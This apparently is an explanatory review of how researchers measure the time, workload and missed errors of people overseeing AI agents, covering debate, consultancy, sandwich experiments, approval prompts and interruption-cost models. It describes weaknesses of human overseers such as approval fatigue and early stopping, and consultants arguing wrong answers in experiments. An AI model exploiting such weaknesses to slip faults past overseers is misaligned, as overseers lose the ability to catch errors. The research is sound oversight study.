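# Measuring what it costs people to oversee AI agents

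## What it costs a person to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent takes a goal, reads files, runs commands, checks the results and continues, sometimes for a long time, before returning anything. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using agents, and in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) cite both figures in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, alongside their own survey of 203 developers.

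An AI agent still needs an overseer, someone to steer it, approve its actions or check its work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when their judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a person can be busy all day without overseeing the agent effectively, which is the first difficulty with measuring oversight by how busy it keeps people.

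### An hour with a coding agent

In this example, a developer wants a billing program to let customers download their invoices. The hour of work is fictional, but its parts are based on *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), an observational study of 19 experienced developers supervising agents on their own projects. The log is based on Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, which describes what the company's coding agent, Claude Code, can export to an employer's records.

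She spends ten minutes on the request, mostly thinking about what would count as finished and which files the agent must leave alone. The log records one event, with a time stamp and the length of the prompt. It would record the same kind of event if she had pasted the request from an old note.

The agent then works for 18 minutes. That is fairly long, though developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described runs of 15 to 25 minutes for prototypes and for advanced users. Meanwhile, she starts on a colleague's bug report and looks over at the agent twice. Park and colleagues treat this waiting as a separate stage from monitoring because their participants did. One participant said of the agent's messages, "Sometimes I read them and sometimes I don't." The log records what the agent does during these minutes, but not her two glances. Claude Code keeps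 a counter of "active time", but it excludes idle time and her work on the bug report.

At minute 28, the agent asks whether to include invoices from closed accounts. She takes a minute to remember what she had asked for and three more to find the company's rule. Then she types "no", which the log records as a two-character prompt.

Next, the agent shows her a permission prompt, asking for approval before it installs a software package. She reads the command and approves it, and the log records an "accept". An optional tracing feature would also record how long the request waited for her, but a ninety-second wait could equally mean that she read the command carefully or that she was away from her desk. This approval is also her only chance to catch a bad command. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any sign in the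 finished code.

She spends the rest of the hour checking the agent's work. She reads the changed files in her own editor, tries a few invoices, and fixes a rounding mistake by hand. Almost none of this appears in the agent's log. Even a full recording of her screen could not show why she was looking at the code. For that reason, *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which sorted every moment of its recorded coding sessions into one of fourteen states, used "code viewing" only as a measure of time.

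An interaction count is any tally of visible exchanges between a person and an AI, such as turns, questions, words or clicks. Her count is three (two prompts and one approval). The accept rate is the share of an AI's suggestions or requests that the person accepts, and hers is 100%. Both numbers are easy to collect, and they are correct if the analyst reads the log carefully. Claude Code also logs a prompt event for turns it starts itself, and it logs an "accept" when a saved rule allows an action or when the tool is inherently safe. These automatic decisions have the source "config" in the log. An analyst who overlooked that label would credit her with dozens of approvals she never gave.

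### The sandwich experiment

This developer could read the code herself. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not do or check unaided. These methods are hard to study because researchers can't tell whether a method worked if nobody can check the answer.

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this. The researcher picks a task on which the model's ability is sandwiched between an ordinary person's and an expert's. The non-expert supervises the model using the method being tested, and the expert takes no part until the end, when they judge the result. Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, an early large language model that had absorbed a vast amount of medical knowledge but was still liable to answer like a random internet user. A commenter on the proposal compared the setup to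 a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract, where the test is whether the pair can do as well as an owner who also knows the law. The commenter thought people had been working on that problem for centuries without finding a good answer.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a relaxed version, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while they answered specialist exam questions or, within five minutes, questions about a 5,000-word story. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each task had only five participants, and the results exclude one from each group who did too well without help to count as a non-expert.

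*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three roles for planning websites. The user picks or ranks options instead of writing out requirements, though in the large runs a language model played the user.

The sandwich design gives researchers a trustworthy verdict on the result, which the developer's hour does not. Researchers still have to choose to measure the time and effort the non-expert put into reaching that result.

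### Five costs

There are at least five things to measure, and they need not rise and fall together.

Active time is the time a person spends working on oversight: writing the request, reading, deciding and testing. Elapsed time overstates it, since the agent runs alone for much of the hour, and keyboard time understates it. Other people also spend active time on the agent's work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, asked respondents how many hours their own tool had saved them or added to their work. That figure leaves out the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. In the example, it would leave out the time someone spends reviewing the invoice feature the next morning.

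Mental workload is how much a task demands of a person's limited attention and memory. Reading unfamiliar code for twenty minutes demands more than renaming files for twenty minutes. The evidence is mixed on whether agents raise or lower mental workload. In the same case study, 31% of technical agent users reported a higher load because of agents and 51% reported a lower one. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents both agreed that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Both answers can be true if people have less work overall but the remaining work is harder.

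*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. In its experiment, reading code with an AI assistant increased workload at every level of experience and for code of every size. The paper attributes this to a second task, managing and checking the assistant, which adds to the original task without reducing it. The experiment tested help with understanding code, so the result may not apply to agents that write it, but the developer's hour clearly includes that second task too.

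Switching away from a task and finding one's place in it again also takes time. A developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) used to do one thing at a time and now "will do 2 or 3 while waiting for AI to respond". When the agent asked the invoice developer a question at minute 28, she spent a minute remembering where she had left off. She lost time again when she went back to the bug report, and this second loss is easy to overlook because a timesheet would count it as work on the bug report.

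Errors let through are the faults in the agent's work or actions that the overseer accepts. They seem different in kind from the other costs, so counting them as a cost needs a separate argument.

After-effects, such as fatigue or lost skill, remain once the hour is over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Their position paper relies on older automation research and developers' self-reports, so lasting skill loss among people who oversee agents is for now a reasonable worry with little long-term measurement behind it. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes a related idea, "cognitive debt", in which developers who accept code they did not build lose their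 understanding of a system faster than they renew it. Its study was too short to measure this, and any one-hour experiment will be too short as well.

### Why a missed error counts as a cost

A measure of an overseer's effort means little without a measure of how well they check, because an overseer can always save effort by checking less. Someone who approves everything without reading it spends almost no time and feels almost no strain, so they would score best if only effort were measured.

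*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring only effort can mislead. In the study, 36 participants used a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, a fault that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, but judged by time alone, the failures would still look like more efficient oversight. Participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing when they caught the defect (62% against 42.5%), and a count of interactions would not capture that time.

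Research on automation distinguishes two ways people let faults through. An error of omission is a failure to notice or act on a problem that the automated system did not flag. The developer would make this error if she shipped agent-written code that passed its tests but dropped the tax line from every invoice. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation or action of the system, such as approving a command that would overwrite the customer database. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting sound work, which causes a delay and perhaps an unnecessary second attempt.

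An overseer's decision to accept or reject something therefore has four possible outcomes. The counts in the table are for decisions made with a conventional permission prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an experiment in which people accepted or rejected agents' requests.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Item is faulty | Error caught: 54 | Error missed: 66 |
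| Item is sound | False rejection: 10 | Rightly accepted: 110 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the overseer catches, here 54 of 120, or 45%. The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the overseer wrongly rejects, here 10 of 120, or about 8%. An accept rate adds together the two cells on the right of the table, which count faulty items accepted (the worst outcome) and sound items accepted (the best).

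Neither rate will do without the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models as overseers, gives the case of a 99% detection rate alongside a 58% false rejection rate. An overseer like that catches nearly everything, mostly by distrusting everything. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, a test that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". The remedy there comes from signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing yes-or-no judgments, which combines the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells faulty from sound:

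d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who rejects faulty and sound items at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many they reject. For the table above, d′ is about 1.26. With a redesigned prompt that showed more of the consequences of the agent's request, participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, but their approvals of legitimate ones fell from 110 to 103. This gives a d′ of about 1.77, so participants had become better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and also more willing to refuse. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from the added information, and there was only weak evidence that the way it was arranged helped.

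Filling in such a table requires already knowing which items are faulty. In ordinary work nobody knows this, so researchers insert known faults, called planted errors, and check whether the overseer catches them.

Interaction counts are popular because they are easy to collect from logs, even for thousands of people. They could be a good proxy for the costs of oversight if each exchange took about the same effort and people checked equally well in the conditions being compared. But if an agent asks half as many questions, it may have understood the task better, or it may have guessed and left the overseer to find out later. The question is when the number of visible exchanges tracks what oversight costs people, including the errors they miss.

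## How oversight experiments count human effort

Scalable oversight experiments test methods that aim to get more out of a person's limited time and attention. Nearly all the experiments measure accuracy carefully, but they provide much less evidence about effort. That evidence is often just the number of turns, the length of a transcript, or a time limit that applied to everyone.

### Fewer turns

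In the website-planning experiment described earlier as an example of the sandwich design, Zhou and colleagues tried to make supervision easy. The user begins with a vague request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system splits the job into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules and user experience. It goes to the end of each branch in turn and asks multiple-choice or ranking questions. The user can also answer "DontCare" for something outside their concern, or "DontKnow" for something they don't understand. After each topic, the system summarizes the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. When no topics remain, a language model turns the preferences into a requirements document.

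To score that document, the researchers wrote a hidden target document for each test case, based on a real website, and split it into separate requirements. A language model then did the marking:

alignment score = target requirements satisfied ÷ all target requirements

Over 37 test cases with GPT-5 as the writer, the question tree scored 0.670, ordinary conversation 0.503, and a coding agent that asked no questions 0.481. The headline gain of 54% over ordinary conversation comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with which the tree scored 0.554 and conversation 0.359. A Gemini agent that asked no questions scored 0.464, so the user got a worse document by answering questions in ordinary conversation than by answering none.

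All of these scores measure the document. Zhou and colleagues call the user's feedback "low-burden" because, they argue, comparing options takes less thought than writing out requirements, and they cite an earlier forum post for this. This is plausible, though people in a study described later found speaking freely less burdensome than choosing between pairs. The experiments can't settle the question because they report no completion times or workload ratings. One test isolated the closed question format and found a modest improvement in the score (4.7% on core functions), which is evidence that the format produces more useful answers, but not that people find it easier.

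The sample conversations with a real user show that a single turn can call for several decisions. While planning a tool to monitor website speed, the system asked three multiple-choice questions in one message, including whether "slow" should mean the time until the main content appears or the time until the server sends its first byte. The user accepted the recommended option for two of the three. For a university website, the system asked the user to rank six business objectives, and the user replied "ABD", which could have taken anywhere from two seconds to ten minutes.

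In the large experiments, the language model that played the user could see the hidden target document. To check the simulation, the researchers compared its answers with those of human annotators on 272 samples. The annotators agreed with one another at a rate of 0.722, and the simulated user agreed with them at 0.677. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored the simulated user only on answers the annotators had agreed on, which were presumably the easier ones. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model gives the answers a person would give, not how long a person needs to arrive at them.

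The study with a real user involved one hired non-expert and 10 cases. The alignment score rose as the user answered more questions, and the user reported that the system "enables detailed and in-depth control". This is an encouraging demonstration, but with one person and no record of time or strain, it can't show whether the method takes little effort.

The closest thing to a measure of burden appears in the training. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward, and one of their rewards was a penalty for questions the user did not care about:

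user reward = −(number of "DontCare" replies ÷ length of the exchange)

The penalty is a sensible way to discourage pointless questions, but it is a proportion, so an agent that asks twenty questions and gets two "DontCare" replies does as well as one that asks ten and gets one. There is no penalty for a relevant question that takes the user 15 minutes to answer, or for a "DontKnow" reply.

The number of turns fell during training, both in total and per topic. The researchers describe this as better efficiency, and it may well be. But elsewhere in the same work, more questions bring higher scores, and the researchers say the tree can keep growing "as long as the user's cognitive load permits". They do not measure that load, so these experiments don't show where the growth should stop.

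### Shorter debates

Efficiency claims based on length predate AI agents. In debate, a method of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who can't check the facts alone decides which is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this method mainly with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges used the debaters' arguments and short quotations to answer questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

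Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a narrowly statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). According to the abstract, debates were also "more efficient, being 68% of the length of consultancies".

That figure matches the number of rounds, which averaged 2.7 for debates and 4.0 for consultancies. But debaters wrote more per round, 1,319 characters against 1,004. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,560 characters of argument in a debate and 4,020 in a consultancy, so a debate judge had about 89% as much to read. The same multiplication for quoted text gives 61%, which is the paper's figure for how much evidence debates needed compared with consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debates took about 10% fewer rounds than consultancies but contained roughly 16% more text, so which format was shorter depends on the unit used.

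Michael and colleagues also built a price for length into the judge's score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The penalty was small enough that, for a judge who was 90% confident, another round was worth having if it raised that confidence by two percentage points. Judges should therefore have continued until they were nearly sure or the debaters had nothing more to offer, but they often stopped early. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after one round. An appendix suggests they stopped early because each extra round also took time and effort, which the penalty did not include.

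Only about six of the 154 human debates ended after one round with the wrong answer, so this kind of early stopping can't explain most of the difference in length. But a short debate isn't necessarily an efficient one, since the judge may have given up early instead of quickly seeing the answer.

Some evidence suggests that debates were easier for the judges. In discussions, the judges agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. Their comments are probably more informative about effort than the 68%, but they come from conversation. The feedback form asked about the clarity of the arguments, the quality of the evidence and the judges' own reasoning, but not about effort.

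One of the published transcripts also shows effort that counting rounds would miss. A judge leaned toward one side because the other had not mentioned weapons, when in fact it had. In the next message the judge apologized, writing "not sure where I was mentally last week". Participants could log in at any time, so a debate might stretch over days and a judge might have to reconstruct the argument before each turn, though this adds only a few lines to the transcript.

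Later debate experiments have mostly controlled how much judges read instead of reporting it as a measure of effort. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words to hold human judges' attention. Judges chose an answer and rated their confidence before and after the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The word limit keeps either debater from winning by tiring the judges, but it also means the experiment can't show how much reading they needed.

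*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used reading times to remove careless participants but did not report them as an outcome. Its 369 judges had to stay on each turn for a minimum time before moving on, and the analysis excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. The main result was that rhetorical tricks, such as jargon or padding, moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The study also recorded judges' confidence and whether they noticed the tricks.

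*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study with 68 human judges, highlights accuracy, changes of belief and confidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses language models as judges and tests whether adding the rebuttals to a transcript reduces their errors. Because the judges are models, the test doesn't show whether the improvement would be worth a person's reading time.

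### Time set by the experimenter

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that recorded more about people's work than most do. Both studies cover a common situation in which the overseer knows that the AI is usually right but not always. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, and an AI's confident answer can create that belief.

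In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. Reading the opposing arguments did not raise overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it did help on questions where the model was wrong.

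The median time was 29 minutes for the four questions, or about seven minutes each. Recchia and colleagues excluded people who averaged under two minutes per question, and they note that seven minutes may not have been enough. They do not report time separately for the two groups. People who saw the opposing arguments had two extra texts to read, so it is unclear how much extra time went into their advantage on the model's mistakes.

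The second study was much more demanding. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions and were paid $17.50 per question. They read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The guided group scored 73%, the other group scored 74%, and ten people who worked without AI help scored 73%. Research made participants in both main groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

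Spending 20 minutes checking each question helped very little, and it sometimes made people more confident in a mistake. This is a reason not to treat time spent as a measure of good oversight.

Participants were also told how long to work, which limits how well time measures their effort. In the first wave of the study, anyone who finished early had to spend the remaining minutes checking other claims in the AI's answer. The guided group did slightly worse in that wave (72% against 74%), and Recchia and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have added cognitive load and split people's attention. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no measure of workload to test it. They tried to convert their screen recordings into time-stamped lists of events in order to teach AI models to imitate the best researchers. The same lists could have shown how participants spent the 20 minutes.

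### Experiments that measure time or workload

A few recent experiments report people's time as a result. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that judging a critique is easier than writing one. At the lowest level, a person solves a problem. At the next, a person compares two solutions and gives an answer. Above that, a person compares two critiques of the solutions, and so on. Thirty-two annotators worked on exam questions at different levels, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, confidence and completion time.

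For Chinese reading comprehension, accuracy rose from 72% for solving to 84% for judging critiques, while the average time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3. For mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%, but the time barely changed (14.6 and 15.5 minutes). Recording only accuracy would have missed that judging critiques saved annotators time in reading comprehension but not in mathematics.

The same times can be used to check whether counting steps measures effort accurately, which is rarely possible. Wen and colleagues compare methods at equal effort by counting each solution or critique as one unit. Judging critiques requires two solutions, two critiques and one final judgment, so it counts as five solutions. This works well in mathematics, where the five steps took about 74 minutes in total and five solutions would have taken 73. In Chinese reading, the steps also took about 74 minutes,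 but five solutions would have taken 89, so the count overstates the effort by about a fifth.

In another part of the experiment, the annotators judged solutions written by AI. On a difficult English test, people working alone scored 34% in 22.4 minutes per question. When they compared two solutions from the stronger of two AI models, they scored 67% in 16.6 minutes. But the model's own solutions were right 66% of the time, so the annotators' work added about one and a half percentage points over accepting what the model wrote. On difficult mathematics questions, they spent 25.4 minutes and added about five and a half points. The times are somewhat rough. The original experiment set a limit of 20 minutes per question but enforced it through deadlines for whole batches of work, and several averages in this later part are above the limit.

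*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) records time in finer detail. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit, and the court must check that the case meets a list of requirements before granting one. Participants reviewed 12 cases, with or without AI recommendations, and the website recorded their decision, confidence and time spent on each requirement. They had 10 minutes per case, while court staff typically take about four. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. A slow reviewer could therefore approve an unmet requirement without deciding to, and the time data help distinguish these cases from deliberate approvals.

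Oversight experiments report workload ratings less often than times. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), people reviewed code under three conditions and rated six aspects of workload. Median mental demand was almost identical across the conditions, at 48.3, 47.1 and 47.9 out of 100, although the review material in the last condition took up more than twice as much storage as in the first. The extra material may have been well organized, or people may have skimmed it. The study also reports how long its software took to process the cases, with a warning that these are not human review times. The same warning would be useful in other studies, because logs of an AI agent's work contain many durations unrelated to the overseer.

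| Study | What the researchers counted | What is missing from the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Requirements met, turns, share of "DontCare" replies | Time and workload |
| Michael and colleagues | Accuracy, confidence, rounds, characters, quoted text | Judges' time and workload |
| Carro and colleagues | Answers and confidence before and after a debate | Time and workload |
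| Liu and colleagues | Verdicts, confidence, tricks noticed; reading speed as a filter | Reading time as an outcome; workload |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Accuracy, confidence, median time overall | Time for each group; workload |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Accuracy, confidence at three points, screen recordings | How people spent the research time; workload |
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy, confidence, minutes per question | Workload |
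| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* | Decisions, confidence, time per requirement | Workload ratings (the website did not collect them) |
| *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* | Six workload ratings, software run time | Human review time |

### The case for counts

Researchers count turns and words because counting is cheap, doesn't interrupt anyone with a questionnaire, and doesn't depend on a participant's mood or memory. Turns and words also seem to mean the same thing in every study, which makes comparison easy. Researchers can count them even when a language model plays the user, which matters a great deal in training, where a system may need thousands of practice conversations. Models that put an explicit price on each question, the subject of the next section, also need something to count.

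Counting turns takes little effort, which is a stronger reason to prefer it to questionnaires than to timing. Software that stores a message can usually store the time as well. Liu and colleagues collected reading times through an ordinary online study, and the court experiment timed every requirement. Such times need some interpretation because people leave their desks, but they are only slightly harder to collect than turn counts.

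Counts of effort are objective in that two analysts who agree on a unit will get the same number, but the choice of unit can determine the result. The debates between human experts were about a third shorter than the consultancies when measured in rounds, but about a tenth shorter in characters. An agent could halve its number of turns by asking two questions at a time, which would look like a large gain in efficiency even though the user did the same work.

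Comparability is the weakest of these merits. Suppose two people each type 40 words to a planning agent. One answers twenty questions about button colors and page titles, at two words each. The other spends an afternoon reading the law, then writes a single 40-word answer about whether the site may keep the records of customers who have asked for deletion. They did equal work if measured in words, and the first person did twenty times as much if measured in turns, but neither count shows which agent was harder to oversee.

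Turn counts from real conversations show a similar problem. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed transcripts from the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered questions with the help of an unreliable assistant. On specialist exam questions, people averaged 4.5 turns when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second dataset the gap was wider, at 3.6 and 5.8. On questions about a story, there was no difference. On the exam questions, people who knew the answer or simply trusted the assistant probably finished quickly, while people who were unsure kept asking. If so, extra turns were mostly a sign of difficulty, and cutting them off would not have made anyone more accurate. The relationship between turns and accuracy also differed between two tasks in one experiment, so comparing turn counts across experiments is even riskier.

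A more serious problem is that word counts miss reading and thinking. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read the AI's answer, did their research and moved a slider, but never sent the AI a message, so the number of conversational turns was zero. If everyone met the 20-minute target, they did about 1,700 hours of research in total.

Counting the words people receive as well as the words they write would be an improvement, and the character counts from the debates show how much it can change a result. But a person can be shown a page without reading it, which is why Liu and colleagues needed minimum viewing times and a speed limit. Two pages of equal length can also differ enormously in how hard they are to judge, since someone checking a proof may spend an hour on one line.

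With simulated users, a count may be the best measure available, because a language model doesn't get tired or lose its place, and its response time depends on the hardware. But the count only measures how much the agent asks. To estimate human effort from it, researchers also have to find out how long real people take to answer the same questions and how demanding they find them. Zhou and colleagues could have started by timing each answer from the one person they hired.

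Counts are most reliable in narrow comparisons, such as when two versions of an agent do the same tasks and ask similar people questions of similar length and difficulty. If people catch as many mistakes with either version, the one that asks fewer questions probably saves them some work.

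## Models that put a price on a person's attention

Counting an agent's questions treats them all as equally burdensome. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to estimate the burden of each interruption more realistically, at first for email alerts and more recently for AI agents. They start from the rule that an agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the expected burden of interrupting the person now. Few people would dispute this rule, but the two amounts are hard to estimate because the agent has to guess what the person is doing and how much difference the answer would make.

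### When to interrupt

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out the rule for a program that decides whether to announce a new email. The program can't observe a person's concentration directly, so it relies on clues such as their calendar, their typing and the noise in their office. It gives each possible state of attention a probability and averages the cost of an alert over those states:

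expected cost of interruption = Σ (probability of each state × cost of the alert in that state)

The benefit of the alert is smaller than the value of the message, because the person would have checked their email eventually. The alert only saves what the delay would have cost. If every minute of delay costs the same amount, then:

value of an immediate alert = cost per minute of delay × expected minutes until the person would have looked anyway

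The program should send the alert if this value is greater than the expected cost of interruption.

Suppose the coding agent from the invoice example has stopped to ask about closed accounts while the developer works on her bug report. Using made-up prices, each minute the agent sits idle costs 50 cents. She would look over at it in ten minutes anyway, so interrupting her now would save $5. An interruption would cost $7 if she is deep in the bug report, which has a 60% chance, and $1 if she is between steps, which has a 40% chance. The expected cost of interrupting is therefore $4.60, so the agent should interrupt. If she were going to look over in eight minutes, interrupting would save only $4, and the agent should wait. She answers one question whether the agent interrupts or waits, so an interaction count would be the same.

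Horvitz and colleagues also considered grouping several messages into one alert. The values of the messages add up, but the person is interrupted only once, so a group can be worth announcing when no single message is. An alert still takes more attention the more information it contains. Similarly, an agent that saves up three questions and asks them together probably takes less of the person's attention than it would with three separate interruptions, but more than it would with one short question.

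An agent can also skip the question and act on its best guess. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), included this option in the design of LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or go ahead and open the calendar. Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if they don't. These example values use a scale from zero to one:

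| Option | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Go ahead | 1.0 | 0 |

The program multiplies each of the two values in a row by its probability, adds the results, and picks the row with the highest total. With these values, it should do nothing if the probability that the user wants help is below 37.5%, ask between 37.5% and 75%, and go ahead above 75%.

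If the user is busier, so that an unwanted question has a value of only 0.4, the range in which the program should ask shrinks to between 50% and 67%. The program then leaves the user alone more often, but it also acts without asking more often. Horvitz allows that an unwanted action may also be worse when someone is concentrating, which would raise the upper threshold again. Still, an agent that gives a lot of weight to unwanted questions and little to mistakes will make more decisions by itself.

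### How much an interruption costs

These calculations need a cost for each interruption. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid one. Participants watched video of themselves at work and marked periods when the cost of interrupting them was low, medium or high. They could then assign a dollar amount to each level for different interruptions, such as a phone call or a visual alert. Software learned to predict the level from their computer activity, their calendar, a microphone and a camera.

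The paper gives detailed results for two people, each with five hours of recordings. For one, the software predicted the right level 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common level. For the other, the figures were 64% and 37%. Using computer activity alone, the software was right 64% of the time for the first person and 60% for the second, which is encouraging for an agent that has no camera in the office.

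These results probably overstate somewhat how well the software would predict a person's level on a new day. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and chose the test slices at random. One participant's level changed only about once every 90 seconds, so nearly every test slice came from the same stretch of work as slices the software had learned from.

When the researchers tested each participant's model on the other participant, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, which was worse than guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people reached 55% and 66%, but the three included the two people it was tested on. A single model for everyone would therefore often misjudge the cost of an interruption, and few overseers will label five hours of video to train their own.

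The dollar amounts are also subjective estimates, which people made afterwards while watching recordings of themselves. They may include annoyance and embarrassment as well as lost work, and people can misjudge all of these. Laboratory experiments can measure part of the cost directly, such as the time a person needs to resume the original task.

### What makes one question cost more than another

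Horvitz's models concentrate on the moment of the interruption. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) instead sets an interruption budget, which limits how many questions an agent may ask, and separately calculates a "user-attention cost" for the questions the agent does ask.

The budget covers only optional requests, which are clarifications, confirmations and suggestions that need a reply. Exchanges that the company's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity, don't count against it. An agent doesn't have to use its whole budget. If it does, the software blocks further optional requests and prompts the agent to continue with the information it has.

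The cost of a conversation is a sum over its optional questions:

A = Σ [1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)]

Each question adds one unit to the measured burden on the user, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. A language model scores both. The readability score depends on whether the message has a clear purpose, makes a single request, avoids jargon, describes any requested action concretely and is as short as it can be. The avoidability score depends on whether the answer is missing from the conversation, unavailable through the agent's tools, necessary for the task and something the user can supply. The model's input includes the conversation up to the question but not the user's reply, so an unhelpful reply doesn't make a sensible question count as avoidable.

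Suppose two shopping agents each ask a customer one question. The first sends a wordy message asking the customer to confirm which order they mean, although they have only one. If the message scores 10 out of 20 for readability and 1 out of 10 for value, it costs 1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. The second asks whether the customer would accept a particular replacement, which only the customer can decide. If that question scores 18 for readability and 9 for value, it costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. Both agents asked the same number of questions, but the first agent's question costs twice as much.

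This is a clear improvement on counting, but the scale is narrow. The formula assigns three units to the worst possible question and one to the best, while real questions can differ much more in the work they create. The invoice developer needed four minutes to answer whether closed accounts should be included, but that question might also have been given 1.2 because it was short, clear and necessary. The formula has no term for the time a person spends finding an answer.

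To compare reward and attention, Zhang and colleagues subtract one from the other:

utility = task reward − λ × A

Here λ is the amount of task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. It differs between people, and the researchers had no measurement of it, so they report reward and cost separately and calculate the λ at which a user would be equally happy with either of two agents.

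### What happened when agents had a budget

The main experiment covered eight language models and 382 tasks in four domains: retail, airline and telecom customer service, and online shopping. Another language model played the customer. It began with a vague request and gave further details only when the agent asked. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per conversation.

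| Question limit | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The two columns on the right differ because many tasks don't depend on optional questions. The figures imply that agents that asked nothing earned about 72% of the reward that agents earned with no limit on questions. Agents limited to one question kept 86% of that reward but lost about half of what asking had added.

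Whether a limit of three questions is worthwhile depends on the user. The questions agents asked beyond that limit added about 1.8 reward points (out of 100) per unit of attention cost, roughly half the average for all their questions. The limit suits users who would give up more than about two points to avoid a unit of attention cost, but those who care mainly about getting the right flight are better off letting the agent keep asking.

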